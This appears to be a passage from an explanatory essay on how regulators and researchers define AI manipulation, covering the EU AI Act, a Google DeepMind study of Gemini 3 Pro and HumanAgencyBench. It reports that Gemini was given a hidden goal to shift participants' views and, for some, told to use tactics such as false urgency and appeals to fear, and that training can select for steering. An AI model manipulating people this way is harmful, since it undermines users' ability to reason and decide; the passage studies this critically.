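Regulators and developers have had to adopt working definitions anyway. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must be intended to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. According to Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory text, common and lawful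 commercial practices, such as those in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

The word "purposefully" is hard to apply when training has selected a behaviour that nobody planned. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a system's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or foreseeable effects. If foreseeable effects are enough, steering that training selected would meet the definition, at least once developers knew that training on approval could produce it.

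In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They treat any such attempt as harmful, even if it fails. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Google DeepMind's evaluation |
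|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Deliberately bypasses or weakens reasoning |
| Effect required | A decision the person would not otherwise have made | None, though the study measures changes in beliefs and behaviour separately |
| Harm required | Significant harm, actual or likely | None beyond the attempt itself |

Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. They then either talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side, or read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment. Gemini had instructions to use manipulative tactics with some participants. With others, it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive them.

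Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, a language model judge found at least one of them in 30.3 percent of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of replies from the other version. Both versions were more persuasive than the cards on three of the four measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other, so using the tactics more often brought no detectable gain in persuasion. But in the health conversations, the version told to manipulate changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards did.

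Neither measure isolates manipulation. Counting tactics can include harmless influence, such as a truthful warning about smoking that appeals to fear, and can miss manipulation that uses none of the eight tactics. Counting changes of view includes those caused by good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. The stakes were also kept low for ethical reasons, so the results do not show whether Gemini could cause harm significant enough to meet the Act's requirement.

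The video app shows how much these definitions leave out. A false "last chance to watch tonight" reminder would count as false urgency in the evaluation, but playing the next clip automatically matches none of the eight tactics. Under the Act, a regulator would have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the girl loses only a little time each evening. Both definitions also largely omit lasting changes in what people want. The Act refers to behaviour, although Franklin and colleagues proposed adding preferences when it was still a draft, and the evaluation measured people's views only within a single session.

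A stricter definition can penalise good teaching. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, deducts three points if an assistant uses subtle tactics to steer users away from a value they have stated, such as introducing counterarguments they did not ask for. Under that rule, an AI tutor that answered "I only care about pop" with an unrequested case for string quartets could lose points for something good music teachers do routinely.
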